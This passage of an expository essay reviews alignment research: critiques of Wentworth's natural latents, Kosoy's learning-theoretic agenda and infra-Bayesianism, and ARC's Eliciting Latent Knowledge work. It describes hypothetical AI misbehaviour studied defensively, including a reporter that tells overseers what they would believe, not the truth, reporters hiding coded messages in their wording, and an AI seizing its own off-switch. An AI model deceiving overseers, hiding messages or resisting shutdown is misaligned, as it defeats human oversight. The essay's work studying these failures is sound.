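Two outside assessments appeared in 2023, before Wentworth published the natural latents framework. Nate Soares of MIRI, who had pursued the same idea some years earlier, questioned Wentworth at length, including throughout a journey of about 36 hours, and found his technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming". Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner wrote a longer critique. They divided Wentworth's hypothesis into nine smaller claims, wrote full proofs of two theorems he had only sketched, and examined how much the theorems supported the claims.

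Both reviews objected that the theorems needed infinitely many variables or infinite distances. Soares asked how they could tell him anything about windows, since "There are only finitely many windows!" Chan, Lang and Jenner gave the example of a spinning gear. Its speed matters to someone a few feet away, but in another galaxy it is lost in the noise, so a theory of infinite distances would discard it along with most everyday concepts. Wentworth agreed, and said the finite case had turned out harder than he expected. Natural latents answer this objection. The error bound still gets worse as the number of parts grows, but grouping the parts helps, as with Carol's two batches.

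Soares's second objection concerned the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which Wentworth had generalised from classical statistics. Roughly, the theorem is that if a small summary captures all the information a large body of data contains about some unknown, then most of the data must follow a particular simple kind of distribution. Soares replied that the theorem assumes small summaries exist, when the puzzle was why the world allows them at all. Wentworth conceded that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems".

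He had hoped to use the same theorem to establish the "maxent" form of abstractions, and his immediate next step in the 2022 version of *The Plan* relied on that form. Chan, Lang and Jenner reported that he had since told them the proof was incorrect and that he thought there was an 80 percent chance the statement itself was false. This probably explains why the maxent algorithms disappeared from his yearly plans. He was candid about the failure with people who asked, but anyone who read only the yearly plans wouldn't have learned of it.

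Natural latents close part of the gap. In the exact case, a natural latent exists if and only if some quantity is always equal in the two parts and the parts are otherwise independent. Nobody has shown how often these conditions hold in the world, or that the resulting summaries are small. Wentworth had once described the claim about small summaries as basically proven. When the three reviewers challenged this, he admitted he had been "a bit overexcited at the time".

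Other objections have held up better. Chan, Lang and Jenner pointed out that information theory doesn't account for how a mind stores its information. If someone encrypts a message with a function that nobody can feasibly reverse, the encrypted version still contains the whole message in information-theoretic terms. Similarly, Bob's latent can determine Alice's even if the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe. Wentworth agreed "totally" in 2023, and representation was still on his list of open problems at the end of 2025, along with the laws that connect high-level variables.

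Wentworth asks about box-and-line diagrams in the 2025 version of *The Plan*, and they are one possible answer on representation. A commenter there suspected that people draw such diagrams because human minds are limited. Nobody diagrams why methanol freezes at −98°C instead of −96°C, because the diagram would have too many arrows for anyone to follow. If the commenter is right, an AI with a better memory might have no use for such diagrams.

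The three reviewers also objected that the results depend on how the world is divided into parts. If two particles are always on the same side of a line, their positions share information, since either one reveals which side the other is on. But if the same system is described by the particles' centre of mass and the distance between them, those two variables may share no information. Wentworth replied that physics is local, so there is a naturally preferred way to divide things up. One reviewer was tentatively sceptical, because physicists routinely use the centre of mass. The 2025 paper doesn't settle this, because it assumes that Alice and Bob agree on the parts.

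Soares had a related doubt about human values. He expected there to be a great many natural abstractions, and thought that which ones a mind pays attention to would depend on its architecture, training and goals. The translation theorem applies only if Bob already models the link between the same two parts that Alice does, so it has no bearing on which parts an AI would model.

Much of the disagreement was about standards of proof. Soares complained that Wentworth's plain-English claims went well beyond his mathematics, and asked him to be more careful. Chan, Lang and Jenner wanted precise statements sooner, noting that the theorems had been out for about a year and a half before anyone formalised them. Wentworth answered that he was trying to find the right answers quickly, and that formalising ideas before he knew which form was right wasted effort. *Natural Latents* largely meets the complaint,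 with exact definitions and full proofs. But the failed proof of August 2025 supports the reviewers, because two outsiders found the flaw within days of starting to check the proof, which its authors had already announced would underpin their future work.

The reviewers' complaint that Wentworth engages too little with earlier research still applies, too. A commenter on the second bounty pointed out that the problem is closely related to Gács–Körner common information, a long-standing topic in information theory. The 2025 paper lists five references, none on common information.

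### Whether networks learn the same abstractions

Chan, Lang and Jenner worried most about the lack of experiments. Wentworth treated his hypothesis as an empirical claim, and three times in 2021 he had sounded optimistic about testing it soon, but almost two years after he announced the project there had been no major test. He replied that he ran experiments when they helped him find the right answer, and that for the details he was unsure of, it was hard to know what an experiment would be measuring.

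The empirical evidence in *Natural Latents* comes from other people's work. Wentworth and Lorell point out that researchers have found what look like human concepts inside neural networks, and that engineers can merge separately trained networks into one that works. They also cite a 2024 study by Minyoung Huh and colleagues suggesting that different modern networks largely converge on common internal representations.

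The three reviewers had found the evidence more mixed. Separate training runs of the language model BERT, for example, generalised differently on later tasks. In a 2023 study that Chan co-wrote, networks trained on simple algebraic operations learned different representations in different orders, even with the same architecture and the same data in the same sequence.

Similar representations would be encouraging for Wentworth, but they don't test his theory, which requires specific variables to meet the two conditions. The only numerical example in the 2025 paper is Carol's coin. Wentworth and Lorell suggested a more direct test when they announced their failed proof. Researchers could search a dataset for sets of three variables in which each mediates between the other two, a sign of a stochastic natural latent, and then compute the quantity the variables share.

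## Vanessa Kosoy's list of required theorems and how far it has been met

Vanessa Kosoy first writes down what a theory of intelligent agents would have to prove, then looks for mathematics that proves it. Wentworth, by contrast, usually starts from an example, such as a box of gas, and looks for the theorem behind it. Kosoy designs algorithms mainly to show that a requirement can be met, and is happy to discard them afterwards.

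For example, one of her smaller requirements, which she calls the Hippocratic principle, is that an AI should not make things worse, by the user's own beliefs, than they would be if the user carried on alone. Byrnes (2021) explains the principle for non-specialists in *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*. An AI that did nothing would meet this requirement, so Kosoy also wanted an algorithm that could do better than the user.

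In her algorithm, the AI and the user share a keyboard, and the AI learns what the user tends to do. Suppose the user correctly believes she has at most a 1 percent chance of ruining her project in the next hour. The AI draws five samples of how she might spend that hour and picks the most promising. Even if it misjudges which plans are dangerous, the risk is at most about 5 percent. The AI takes over the keyboard only when the expected benefit outweighs the added risk.

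The proof assumes that the user judges her own risk of disaster accurately, which many people don't. But Kosoy starts with strong assumptions and then weakens them. One earlier algorithm required a user whose most likely action was always the best one. Another required a user who sometimes took the best action and never made an irreversible mistake. The Hippocratic algorithm requires less than either, so the assumptions are at least becoming more realistic.

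### Regret, traps and passwords

Most of Kosoy's requirements are regret bounds. Suppose a gambler plays $N$ rounds on a set of slot machines, each paying between −1 and +1 per play. If the best machine pays $\mu^*$ on average, and $r_n$ is what the gambler receives in round $n$, the expected regret is

$$R(N) = N\mu^* - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=1}^{N} r_n\right].$$

Regret is how much a gambler loses by not knowing from the start which slot machine is best. A regret bound is a proved upper limit on that loss.

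A standard algorithm estimates the highest average payout that is still plausible for each machine, and plays the machine with the highest estimate. That machine either turns out to be good or gives the gambler evidence to correct the estimate. With $K$ machines and $N$ plays, the regret is at most $8\sqrt{KN\ln N} + 3K$. Kosoy's master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), uses this known result as background. For two machines, the limit is about 3,440 over 10,000 plays and about 42,060 over a million. The limit on the average loss per play therefore falls from about 0.34 to about 0.04, and continues to fall with more plays.

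A learner playing slot machines loses only one round when it makes a bad play. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy describes a harder case, where one door leads permanently to a good outcome and another leads permanently to a bad one. A learner can't find out which is which without going through one of them, so no algorithm has a useful regret bound. Kosoy calls the bad door a trap. In some of her work, the AI avoids traps by letting a human act whenever it isn't confident that an action is safe.

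Passwords cause a different problem. Kosoy would like a learner's regret to depend on how much information it has to learn. A 20-bit password contains little information, but there are about a million such passwords, so a learner that has to guess will need about half a million attempts on average. Kosoy suspects the usual definition of regret is at fault. Because the password is random, a cleverer learner couldn't work it out either, and a fair definition might not count this as a failure to learn. She has sketched bounds that treat random information separately from structure a learner could discover, but hasn't proved them.

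### How the list changed between 2018 and 2023

Kosoy starts from AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI treats every computer program as a hypothesis about its world, gives shorter programs more weight, updates on what it observes, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. Most of the items on Kosoy's list are problems with AIXI.

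| Requirement in 2018 | Requirement in 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Start from hypotheses that favour simplicity, cover a very wide range of worlds and allow efficient learning | Start from simple hypotheses that an agent can compute with and that are rich enough for the real world | Reworded |
| Handle traps | Handle traps | Kept |
| Cope with a world as complex as the agent, or more so | Cope with a true world that is not among the hypotheses | Reworded |
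| Allow for a world that can alter the agent's own program | Stop judging simplicity from the agent's own viewpoint | Reworded, with a new meaning |
| Explain what an imperfectly rational agent values | Explain which systems are agents, and what they want | Reworded |
| Give sensible results in games, as a test of the theory | Prove guarantees for several interacting agents | Became a requirement |
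| None | Handle password-guessing games | Added |
| None | Allow goals about things the agent can't observe | Added |
| Resolve decision-theory paradoxes | None | Dropped as a separate problem |
| Analyse recursive self-improvement | None | Dropped as a separate problem |

The paradoxes disappeared partly because Kosoy thinks she has made progress on them. They involve worlds in which someone has predicted the agent's choice and already acted on the prediction, and she counts a way to represent such worlds as one of her results. Self-improvement remains part of her work on "metacognitive" agents, which can run programs and learn from the outputs, including how to improve their own learning.

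Kosoy wrote in 2023 that the agenda had kept its spirit but now had "slightly different priorities". She didn't say what happened to each item on the old list, so readers have to compare the two versions to find out. Most of the changes make the requirements broader or more precise, and none looks like an attempt to turn a failure into a success.

### Worlds the learner can't describe

Many regret bounds assume that the problem is realizable, meaning that the true world is one of the learner's hypotheses. Kosoy argues that real agents face non-realizable problems, because an agent's hypotheses must be simple enough for it to compute with, while the world contains the agent itself and much else. Other agents make this worse, since if Alice and Bob each try to predict the other by simulation, the simulation never ends.

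Suppose a learner has to predict a sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. Each of its hypotheses is a program that predicts the whole sequence, and the odd bits come from a process more complicated than any of these programs. Eventually an odd bit will contradict each program, including those that were right about all the even bits. The learner then has no hypothesis left, even though the even bits follow an obvious pattern. Kosoy gave a version of this example on a podcast.

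Infra-Bayesianism, the theory that Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, lets a hypothesis stay silent about part of the world. A hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, which means that it also contains every mixture of its members. "Even bits are 0" becomes the set of all distributions in which the even bits are certain to be 0, whatever happens to the odd ones. The agent judges each policy $\pi$ by the worst distribution $\mu$ in the set $\Phi$, and picks the policy whose worst case is best:

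$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\mu \in \Phi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}[U],$$

where $U$ is the agent's utility.

Suppose the agent scores one point for each bit it predicts correctly. It will get every even bit right. If it predicts the odd bits by a fixed rule, then in the worst sequence every odd bit is the opposite of its prediction, so it can guarantee only half the points. If it flips a fair coin for each odd bit, and its opponent has to choose the bit without seeing the coin, it will get half the odd bits right on average, for an expected score of three quarters of the points. No policy can guarantee a higher expected score, because the odd bits might themselves be coin flips.

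Three quarters is then the standard for measuring regret. Suppose a learner knows only that either the even bits or the odd bits are always 0. It can predict 0 every time until it sees a 1, which reveals which bits are arbitrary, and then flip a coin for those bits. It makes no mistakes before the first 1. It scores nothing on the first 1, while an agent that knew which bits were always 0 would expect to score half a point. After that, the two have the same expected score. The learner's regret is therefore at most half a point, however long the sequence.

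This standard can seem too lenient. If the odd bits all happen to be 1, an observant person would soon get an almost perfect score, but the learner would keep guessing them at random. Adding hypotheses fixes this. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that a learner with low regret on all its hypotheses must do about as well as the most favourable true one guarantees. If "even bits are 0 and odd bits are 1" is among them, the learner must learn the pattern.

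A conventional learner could treat the odd bits as coin flips and predict them just as well. But it would pay $45 for a ticket worth $100 if the next odd bit is 1, and an opponent who controls that bit could take the $45 every time. An infra-Bayesian agent with no opinion about the odd bits would pay nothing for the ticket. In her thesis, Kosoy notes that people show similar caution. They usually pay less to bet on a ball from an urn with an unknown mix of colours than from an urn they know to be half red and half black.

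The choice to plan for the worst case still needs to be justified. When Kosoy later reviewed her 2023 post, she listed as a conjecture that a set of axioms might single out this rule. A proof would largely settle whether the rule is the right one.

### What the new theorems cover

Before Kosoy published the 2023 list, she and Appel had worked out how to update these sets of distributions consistently as evidence comes in. Her thesis on imprecise bandits, which she had listed as forthcoming, followed in 2024. In a bandit problem, the agent faces the same kind of choice every round, such as which slot machine to play.

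One example in the thesis is a city that sets its traffic lights each day. Residents choose between the beach and the cinema for reasons that are hard to predict, but the total number of trips has a constant average. Each hypothesis specifies that average but not how the trips divide between the two destinations. The regret of Kosoy's algorithm grows roughly as $\sqrt{N}$ over $N$ days, so the average daily regret shrinks towards zero. Regret here is the loss relative to the light settings that would do best if drivers behaved in the worst way the hypothesis allows. If the actual drivers are more cooperative, the city could have done better with other settings, and regret doesn't include that missed improvement.

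The thesis addresses the non-realizability requirement. In a summary, Kosoy wrote that its main significance was "solidifying our confidence that infra-Bayesianism is a viable approach", along with a better understanding of the approach's regret bounds. That seems fair, since a bandit agent never has to plan several steps ahead, and Kosoy left agents that do to future work.

Appel and Kosoy took part of that step in 2025. Their theory of robust online decision making covers agents that plan through an episode and then start again. In one of their examples, a household robot's hypotheses can give fixed probabilities for how objects move, but only sets of probabilities for what the people in the house will do.

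This paper also helps meet the non-realizability requirement, and it goes beyond one item on the 2023 list. Kosoy wanted an infra-Bayesian version of a particular measure of how hard a set of hypotheses is to learn, and later added the note "We did even better" to the list. The new measure gives upper and lower bounds on regret. The bounds don't match, but they are close enough to determine whether regret can grow as the number of rounds raised to a power less than one, in which case the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

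The authors also improved an earlier bound for worlds with a limited number of states. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, episodes of $H$ steps and $T$ episodes, the old and new bounds are, up to logarithmic factors,

$$H^2\,(SAT^2)^{1/3} \quad \text{and} \quad H\sqrt{S^3AT}.$$

The new bound grows more slowly with $T$ but much faster with $S$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is better once $T$ exceeds $S^7A/H^6$. With two actions and ten-step episodes, that threshold is 20 episodes for ten states and 200 million episodes for 100 states.

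Real worlds have far more than 100 states. As Kosoy pointed out in 2023, a world of separate objects has a state for every combination of the objects' states, so 20 objects with ten possible states each give $10^{20}$. The new algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether any algorithm could achieve regret of this kind in a feasible amount of time. The paper makes no progress on traps, because the agent starts afresh after every episode and so nothing it does can harm it permanently.

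Kosoy wants what she calls a frugal compositional language, which would describe worlds with huge numbers of states in a form an agent can still compute with. One candidate builds large worlds from small ones, by putting parts that don't interact side by side and by stacking slow processes on top of fast ones. The agent can compute the best plan efficiently, but as of 2023 the regret bounds had not yet been proved. Kosoy also thinks neural networks may already learn in roughly the way she wants. She has made a forecast about a theory of deep learning, but gives the work low priority because many others are doing it and a breakthrough could make AI much more capable.

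In her later review, she called the language problem "still very much open" and mentioned some preliminary results. They appeared in *Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025), where a learner predicts a set of possible outcomes. The prediction is correct if the set includes what happens and nothing that the true rule forbids. For example, after reading "2==" in Python code, the learner should allow "3" or "x" next, but not "#".

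She proved that the number of mistakes over $N$ rounds must stay below a fixed limit, grow roughly as $\sqrt{N}$, or grow in proportion to $N$, depending on the set of hypotheses. Even the first case can be much harder than ordinary prediction. Suppose a town has 1,024 shops, and exactly one of them takes only cash. If the learner predicts "cash only" for a shop and a customer pays by card, that mistake rules out just that shop. If it predicts "cash or card" at the cash-only shop, it is wrong every time. It can make 1,023 mistakes, whereas a learner in ordinary online learning with 1,024 hypotheses need not make more than ten.

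This paper helps meet the requirement for usable hypotheses only indirectly, because its learner makes predictions but does not act. It also assumes that one of the hypotheses is true, an assumption that infra-Bayesianism is meant to weaken. Another paper, on predicting sequences, followed in April 2026.

### Physicalism and the monotonicity problem

Kosoy says that AIXI gives itself a privileged position in the universe, because it assigns higher prior probability to worlds that are simpler to describe in terms of its own observations. Scientists don't judge simplicity this way. The laws of physics are simple as statements about particles and fields, but would be very complicated as statements about the colours reaching one person's retina.

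This could be dangerous. Paul Christiano described a scenario in which a powerful civilisation runs simulations of an AI's exact circumstances. The AI notices that it might be in one and starts acting to please the simulators. Kosoy argues that an influential agent such as this AI would take the possibility of being simulated much more seriously than its user would, because few simulators would bother to imitate the user's point of view.

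Infra-Bayesian physicalism is her attempt to remove the privileged position. Its hypotheses are about which computations the universe is running, and the agent is just one of them. Because the AI observes the user closely, a simulation good enough to fool it would also have to include the user. If both reason as physicalists, they should take the simulation about equally seriously. Kosoy conjectures more generally that two physicalist agents with similar starting beliefs and mostly the same evidence will end up agreeing. The conjecture is informal, and she notes that physicalism has no general rule for updating beliefs, so even "end up agreeing" is hard to define.

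The framework came with what Kosoy called a "bizarre constraint" on values, the monotonicity principle, under which an agent can't object to a computation running. It could not, for example, count a detailed simulation of someone being tortured as worse than no simulation at all. In 2023, Kosoy said she had only "wildly speculative explanations" for why values should work like this. In a later review, she called the principle "by far the biggest issue with the framework".

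By then she had proposed a solution that she called "seemingly satisfactory", and an article on physicalism without the principle appeared in April 2025. This is one of the clearest entries in her record because she named a serious defect in her own theory, left the original description in place, and added a note when she thought she had repaired it. She has also renamed the framework Formal Computational Realism.

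### An alignment proposal that is still informal

Physicalist Superimitation is Kosoy's proposal for using all this to align an AI. For each hypothesis about the world, the AI would follow these steps:

1. Find all the agents.
2. Work out which of them is the user, and discard the hypothesis if there is no such agent or more than one.
3. Infer the user's utility function from the program the user is running.
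4. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility for the user, averaged over all remaining hypotheses.

For example, the AI might be switched on in a room with its user, who reads its messages on a screen while it watches through a camera. Each quickly affects the other, which would distinguish the user from every other agent. Kosoy adds that the designers would have to make sure nothing else in the room counts as an agent. The AI would infer the user's goals only from the time before it began to influence the user, so it would gain nothing by changing what the user wants.

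In 2023 Kosoy called the proposal "fairly speculative" and placed it at the first of three stages, an informal model. Reaching each of the next two stages, a rigorous toy model and then a semi-realistic one, depends on unfinished work.

Finding agents requires a measure of how far a system's behaviour is directed at a goal. Kosoy has defined one for idealised cases and proved a few basic properties, but said she didn't know much else about it. On inferring goals, she conjectured that in one ideal case, two utility functions that lead to the same behaviour must be essentially the same. She later added a note that the conjecture as stated is false. It fails when two utility functions differ only in what they assign to situations the agent never enters, since the agent behaves the same way under both. She thinks other versions may be true.

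The aim itself also has a problem. The AI can presumably infer a person's goals perfectly only if that person already pursues them perfectly, which leaves the AI nothing to improve. With a real person, errors in the inferred goals might cancel out the benefit of pursuing them better. Kosoy's best answer is to give the AI more computing power than the user, so that it can work out things the user couldn't.

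Kosoy doesn't treat the proposal as the main reason for her agenda, and expects the theory to help with other alignment methods. In 2023 she judged that overall progress per hour of work had been "pretty good", and that no obstacle had cast doubt on the whole programme. She also wrote that most of the work was still ahead, and that it was much harder to say whether a solution would arrive in time. Readers can check which theorems exist, but because nearly all of her directions lack dates, they can't tell whether she is behind schedule.

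### Is it the right list?

Kosoy could prove everything on her list and still have an unsafe AI if the list left something out. Byrnes discussed this worry by comparing her "desiderata-first" work with "algorithms-first" work like his own. Algorithms-first researchers pick an algorithm that might be developed into AGI, such as the brain's or a neural network's, and ask how to make it safe.

Byrnes soon decided that this difference mattered less than it seemed, because anyone who proves something useful about an algorithm can call the result a desideratum, and people write desiderata with some algorithms in mind. He was more troubled that the failures alignment researchers worry about hardly appear in Kosoy's proofs. For example, an AI might seize control of its own off-switch. In Kosoy's approach, this would give the AI a bad score, and the regret bound rules out bad scores, so the AI won't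 do it. Byrnes couldn't find a flaw in the argument but thought it "seems too easy".

Kosoy replied with a comparison to cryptography, where a proof that a protocol is secure covers every possible attack without listing them all, if the model's assumptions hold. Finding such a proof takes a lot of hard work. She added that she does use the known failures to check whether her models have accidentally assumed a problem away.

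This is a good answer to the charge that the argument is too easy, but it doesn't show that the list is complete, because a missing requirement would be a flaw in the model itself. Byrnes describes one such gap, which is that Kosoy's guarantees cover only what the AI sends through its intended output, not what it might do by exploiting a bug in its operating system. Kosoy has suggested running the AI under a form of encryption that lets a program work on data without decrypting it, but this is extremely slow.

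Kosoy's own work provides a better example, because she found an important problem missing from her earlier list by studying a specific failure, much as Byrnes recommends. In 2018, she expected regret bounds to protect an AI from Christiano's simulators, as long as it could hand control to a human at the crucial moment. She warned that this might fail if the AI became too confident that it was in a simulation. She later wrote that thinking about the same attack had led her to formulate the problem of the agent's privileged position, which is now one of the five main problems on her list.

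Byrnes also argued that Kosoy was thinking about a narrow class of algorithms, which adjust their confidence in a fixed set of hypotheses. She answered that she was thinking about a class of desiderata. In her view, the regret of any reasonable learning algorithm for agents must vanish in the long run, relative to "some natural prior" (a set of starting beliefs). It is hard to see what could refute this while nobody can say which priors are natural, and Kosoy concedes that the right ones for deep learning are still unknown.

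Byrnes and Kosoy disagree least about how an advanced AI would form new ideas. Byrnes thinks it would have to experiment with its own thoughts, pursue subgoals and learn which lines of thinking are useful. He expects this to be dangerous by default, since such an AI might seize its off-switch so that it could keep thinking. He doubts that anyone could prove a regret bound for it without tackling that danger directly. Kosoy agreed that an AI would need to learn in this way and said she was trying to formalise exactly this in the work on metacognitive agents. In her later review she called that framework "increasingly important" and said an in-depth analysis was "still pending".

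## ARC's first test: a way to elicit latent knowledge that survives every counterexample

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) began in 2021 with the problem of how to get an AI to report what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) calls this problem ELK. Kosoy accepts an algorithm once she has a theorem about it, but nobody could yet define ELK well enough to prove theorems about it. ARC therefore judged proposals by a different, strict test. A proposal fails if anyone can describe a single plausible case in which it breaks.

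### A diamond in a vault

Suppose an owner keeps a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. The machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI operates it. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the cameras will show if the AI carries out a given plan. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the AI searches for plans that lead to such videos.

One plan might trap a burglar, while another might let the burglar take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera. Both videos show a diamond safe on its pedestal, but to predict the second one correctly, the predictor must have taken the photograph into account. ELK is the problem of eliciting knowledge like this, which the predictor uses but the video doesn't reveal.

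The owner could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues thought this sensible but didn't want to rely on it, because a capable enough AI might find a plan that fools every camera. They wanted to ask the AI directly, by training an extra component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

The obvious way to train a reporter is on cases that people understand, in the hope that it will keep answering honestly in cases they don't. Christiano and colleagues pointed out that two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" finds the predictor's internal record of the diamond and puts it into words. A "human simulator" works out what a person watching the video would conclude and reports that.

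The direct translator and the human simulator both answer "yes" when the diamond is plainly there and "no" when a burglar carries it past the camera. They disagree only when someone steals the diamond without leaving a visible trace, and people can't label those cases correctly because the theft would fool them. Mistakes in the training data even favor the human simulator. If people mislabel three cases in a thousand, the human simulator copies the mistakes and gets a perfect score, while the direct translator gets 997 out of 1,000.

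### Building and breaking

Christiano and colleagues wanted a training strategy "for which we can't think of any counterexamples, despite trying hard". The resulting AI also had to cost about as much to train and run as the ordinary version and do its original job about as well. Otherwise, developers would have a reason to use the unsafe version.

A counterexample can be unlikely, but it must be clear. The AI must understand the question, know the right answer, and still give an unambiguously wrong one. A case where a burglar swaps the diamond for a fake qualifies, but one where he replaces its atoms one at a time over many years does not, because people could argue about whether it was still the same diamond. Christiano and colleagues had no definition of "knowing", but they didn't need one as long as every strategy failed in cases that nobody would dispute.

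They described the research as a game between a builder, who proposes strategies, and a breaker, who tries to defeat them. One researcher can play both parts. Here is a round from their report, with invented numbers for the timing:

1. The builder starts with a burglar who steals the diamond behind a fake screen, which later tears. Suppose the predictor works through events in 100 steps, with the theft at step 30 and the tear at step 90. A direct translator can answer "no" at step 30. A human simulator has to reach step 90 to find out that viewers will notice. The builder therefore proposes to penalise reporters for how much of the predictor's work they wait for, and for how much computation they do themselves.
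2. The breaker describes a more careful burglar. At step 20, this one rigs the camera so that it will always show the diamond. The theft comes at step 60, and only if nobody will be able to detect it.
3. The builder says what a good reporter should do, which is to wait until step 60 and answer "no".
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the training might produce instead. It answers "yes" as soon as it can tell either that the diamond will be safe or that viewers will believe it is. Viewers are never fooled in training, so this shortcut never gives a wrong answer there. If it ever saves time, the penalty favours it. Faced with the careful burglar, this reporter answers "yes" at step 20.
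5. The builder can reply that the breaker's case is impossible or inconsistent. If that doesn't work, the strategy has failed and the builder needs a new one.

Other strategies failed for different reasons. A penalty on complicated reporters works only while translation is simpler than simulating a person, which requires a whole model of how people think. As the predictor grows, that model stays the same size, but the predictor may store "diamond" in a more convoluted way, until translation is the more complicated job. The builder could also ask a person to tamper with the vault and label the results, since that person knows what really happened. This covers only tricks that people can think of, and the AI might exploit some fact about transistors that no human knows. AI assistants could teach people such facts, but training the assistants might take far more computation than training the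 original predictor, which would break the rule limiting extra computation.

### What a counterexample can and can't settle

This test is quick because researchers can try many strategies on paper in the time it would take to program one. They can also consider AI that is too advanced to exist yet. The test meets most of the requirements for a good success criterion. Christiano and colleagues published it before most of the work, and people outside the project can apply it. They also said it would count against the whole project if they found a case that defeated every algorithm they could think of and undermined their intuition that ELK ought to be possible.

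But a counterexample is weak evidence about what will happen in practice, so a strategy that fails ARC's test may still be among the best available. Christiano and colleagues thought that even the obvious strategy, training on easy questions, might well produce an honest reporter. When they listed what they would do if someone handed them a powerful AI with little warning, they included several strategies they had just found counterexamples to. They would train many reporters in different ways and treat a plan as suspect if any reporter reported tampering.

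Passing the test would also be limited evidence that a method works because, unlike the proofs Kosoy wants, it would cover only the cases someone had thought of. In most of the report's cases, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. They didn't know whether this simplified version of the problem contained 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty.

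Progress is the hardest thing to judge, because a strategy that nearly works fails the test just as a hopeless one does. Christiano and colleagues argued that they had made progress because several of their techniques seemed able to handle the simplest version of the problem. They were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. They didn't define "significant", so an outsider can't check whether they reached this milestone.

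### The 2022 prize

In January and February 2022, ARC paid other people to play the builder. Under the rules in ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), entrants had to propose a strategy that handled all the counterexamples ARC had described so far, so that the breaker would need a new one, but they didn't have to solve ELK. ARC listed nine features that a difficult case might have, and warned entrants that it might add more counterexamples during the contest.

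This made the test easier for outsiders to apply, because they could check an idea against the list before submitting it. ARC still decided what counted as a new counterexample. It offered $5,000 for a proposal that met the basic standard, and up to $50,000 for one it hadn't considered that either seemed promising enough or took a new idea to break. It also paid four people smaller sums for earlier proposals. One was David Dalrymple, who later led ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme.

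In the first round, ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them, as it announced in *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022). The final figures are in ARC's *ELK prize results* (2022):

| | Number | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals received | 197 | |
| Prizes | 32 | $5,000 to $20,000 each |
| Honourable mentions | 24 | $1,000 each |
| Total awarded | 56 | $274,000 |

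The prizes averaged about $7,800, and nobody received the top award of $50,000.

The most popular winning idea was to reward the reporter when its answers helped a second AI with a task, such as guessing the predictor's internal state. A human simulator should do badly at this, since it passes on only what viewers would believe.

The breaker's first reply was that the reporter could use its wording as a code. For example, "the diamond is there" and "the diamond's there" could mean different things. ARC thought this trick would essentially always be available, so it gave only honourable mentions to proposals that the trick defeated. Better proposals restricted the reporter to short answers and checked them for consistency with one another. To defeat these, the breaker had to suppose that the reporter could hide its code in details that nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far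 side of the moon. Proposals that forced the breaker to assume this won prizes, though they still failed ARC's original test.

ARC wrote that several submissions contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to it, and that their number and quality had surprised it. But most submissions explored approaches it had already considered, and it had "underestimated how much convergence there would be". ARC lists 16 people or teams as winners under the "useful to another AI" idea alone. The overlap could mean that the researchers had already found most of the good ideas, or that entrants had similar ideas because they had all read the same report.

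ARC said it had made "many fuzzy judgment calls" in judging the contest, applied slightly different standards in the two halves, and no doubt made plenty of mistakes that it didn't have time to correct. It also warned that the lack of a prize was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value. The number of winners is therefore a poor measure of progress on ELK. ARC also wanted more people to understand the problem well enough to contribute, and an entrant wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* that the contest existed mostly to find potential researchers for ARC to hire.

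### Asking whether the reason is the usual one

By the end of 2022, ARC had concentrated on one approach, mechanistic anomaly detection, which it explained in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). Mark Xu later introduced it to the interviewer Daniel Filan with the example of a factory. The managers may not know how to define a bad widget, but if most widgets are good, they can set aside any whose measurements are far from average. Similarly, the method checks whether a model's output arises for the usual reasons, even if the output itself looks normal.

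In the vault example, researchers would start with cases where the diamond appears on camera because it is there. They would then look for an explanation of how the predictor's internal workings lead it to predict a diamond in those cases. When the AI proposes a new plan, they would check whether that explanation still applies.

Suppose the usual explanation is that light reflects off a stable arrangement of atoms. If a burglar swaps the diamond for a perfect replica between two frames of video, the picture won't change. But the arrangement now looks stable only because the burglar copied it, so the usual explanation no longer applies. The researchers wouldn't need to have thought of replicas or to know how the predictor represents a diamond.

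More generally, let $f(x)$ be a number that the model computes from an input $x$, and let $\mathbb{E}[f]$ be its average over the trusted cases. For a new input $x^*$, the problem is to find how much of the difference $f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$ comes from the reasons that explain why $f$ varies across the trusted cases.

Real training data may include some tampering that nobody noticed, so ARC suggested a cautious rule. Researchers choose a small number $\varepsilon$ that they are confident exceeds the share of cases with bad reasons. They consider every set of reasons that explains at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the trusted cases. If any of these sets fails to explain the new case, they treat that case as suspect.

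Suppose the diamond appears safe in the trusted cases for three reasons. In 90 percent of them nobody tries to steal it, in 9.5 percent the vault stops a burglar, and in 0.5 percent someone tampers with the camera. Let $\varepsilon$ be 1 percent. If we leave out tampering, the other two reasons still explain 99.5 percent of the cases, which is enough. They can't explain a new case of tampering, so the rule flags it. If we leave out the stopped burglars, the other two reasons explain only 90.5 percent, which is too little. Every acceptable set of reasons must include the stopped burglars, so the rule lets through a new case where the vault stops a burglar.

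If the vault had stopped burglars in only 0.5 percent of the cases, the rule would flag that too. An AI that invented a new defence would therefore look as suspicious as one that tampered with the camera. ARC had a tentative idea for fixing this but had mostly set it aside until it knew more about explanations.

### Progress, replacement or retreat?

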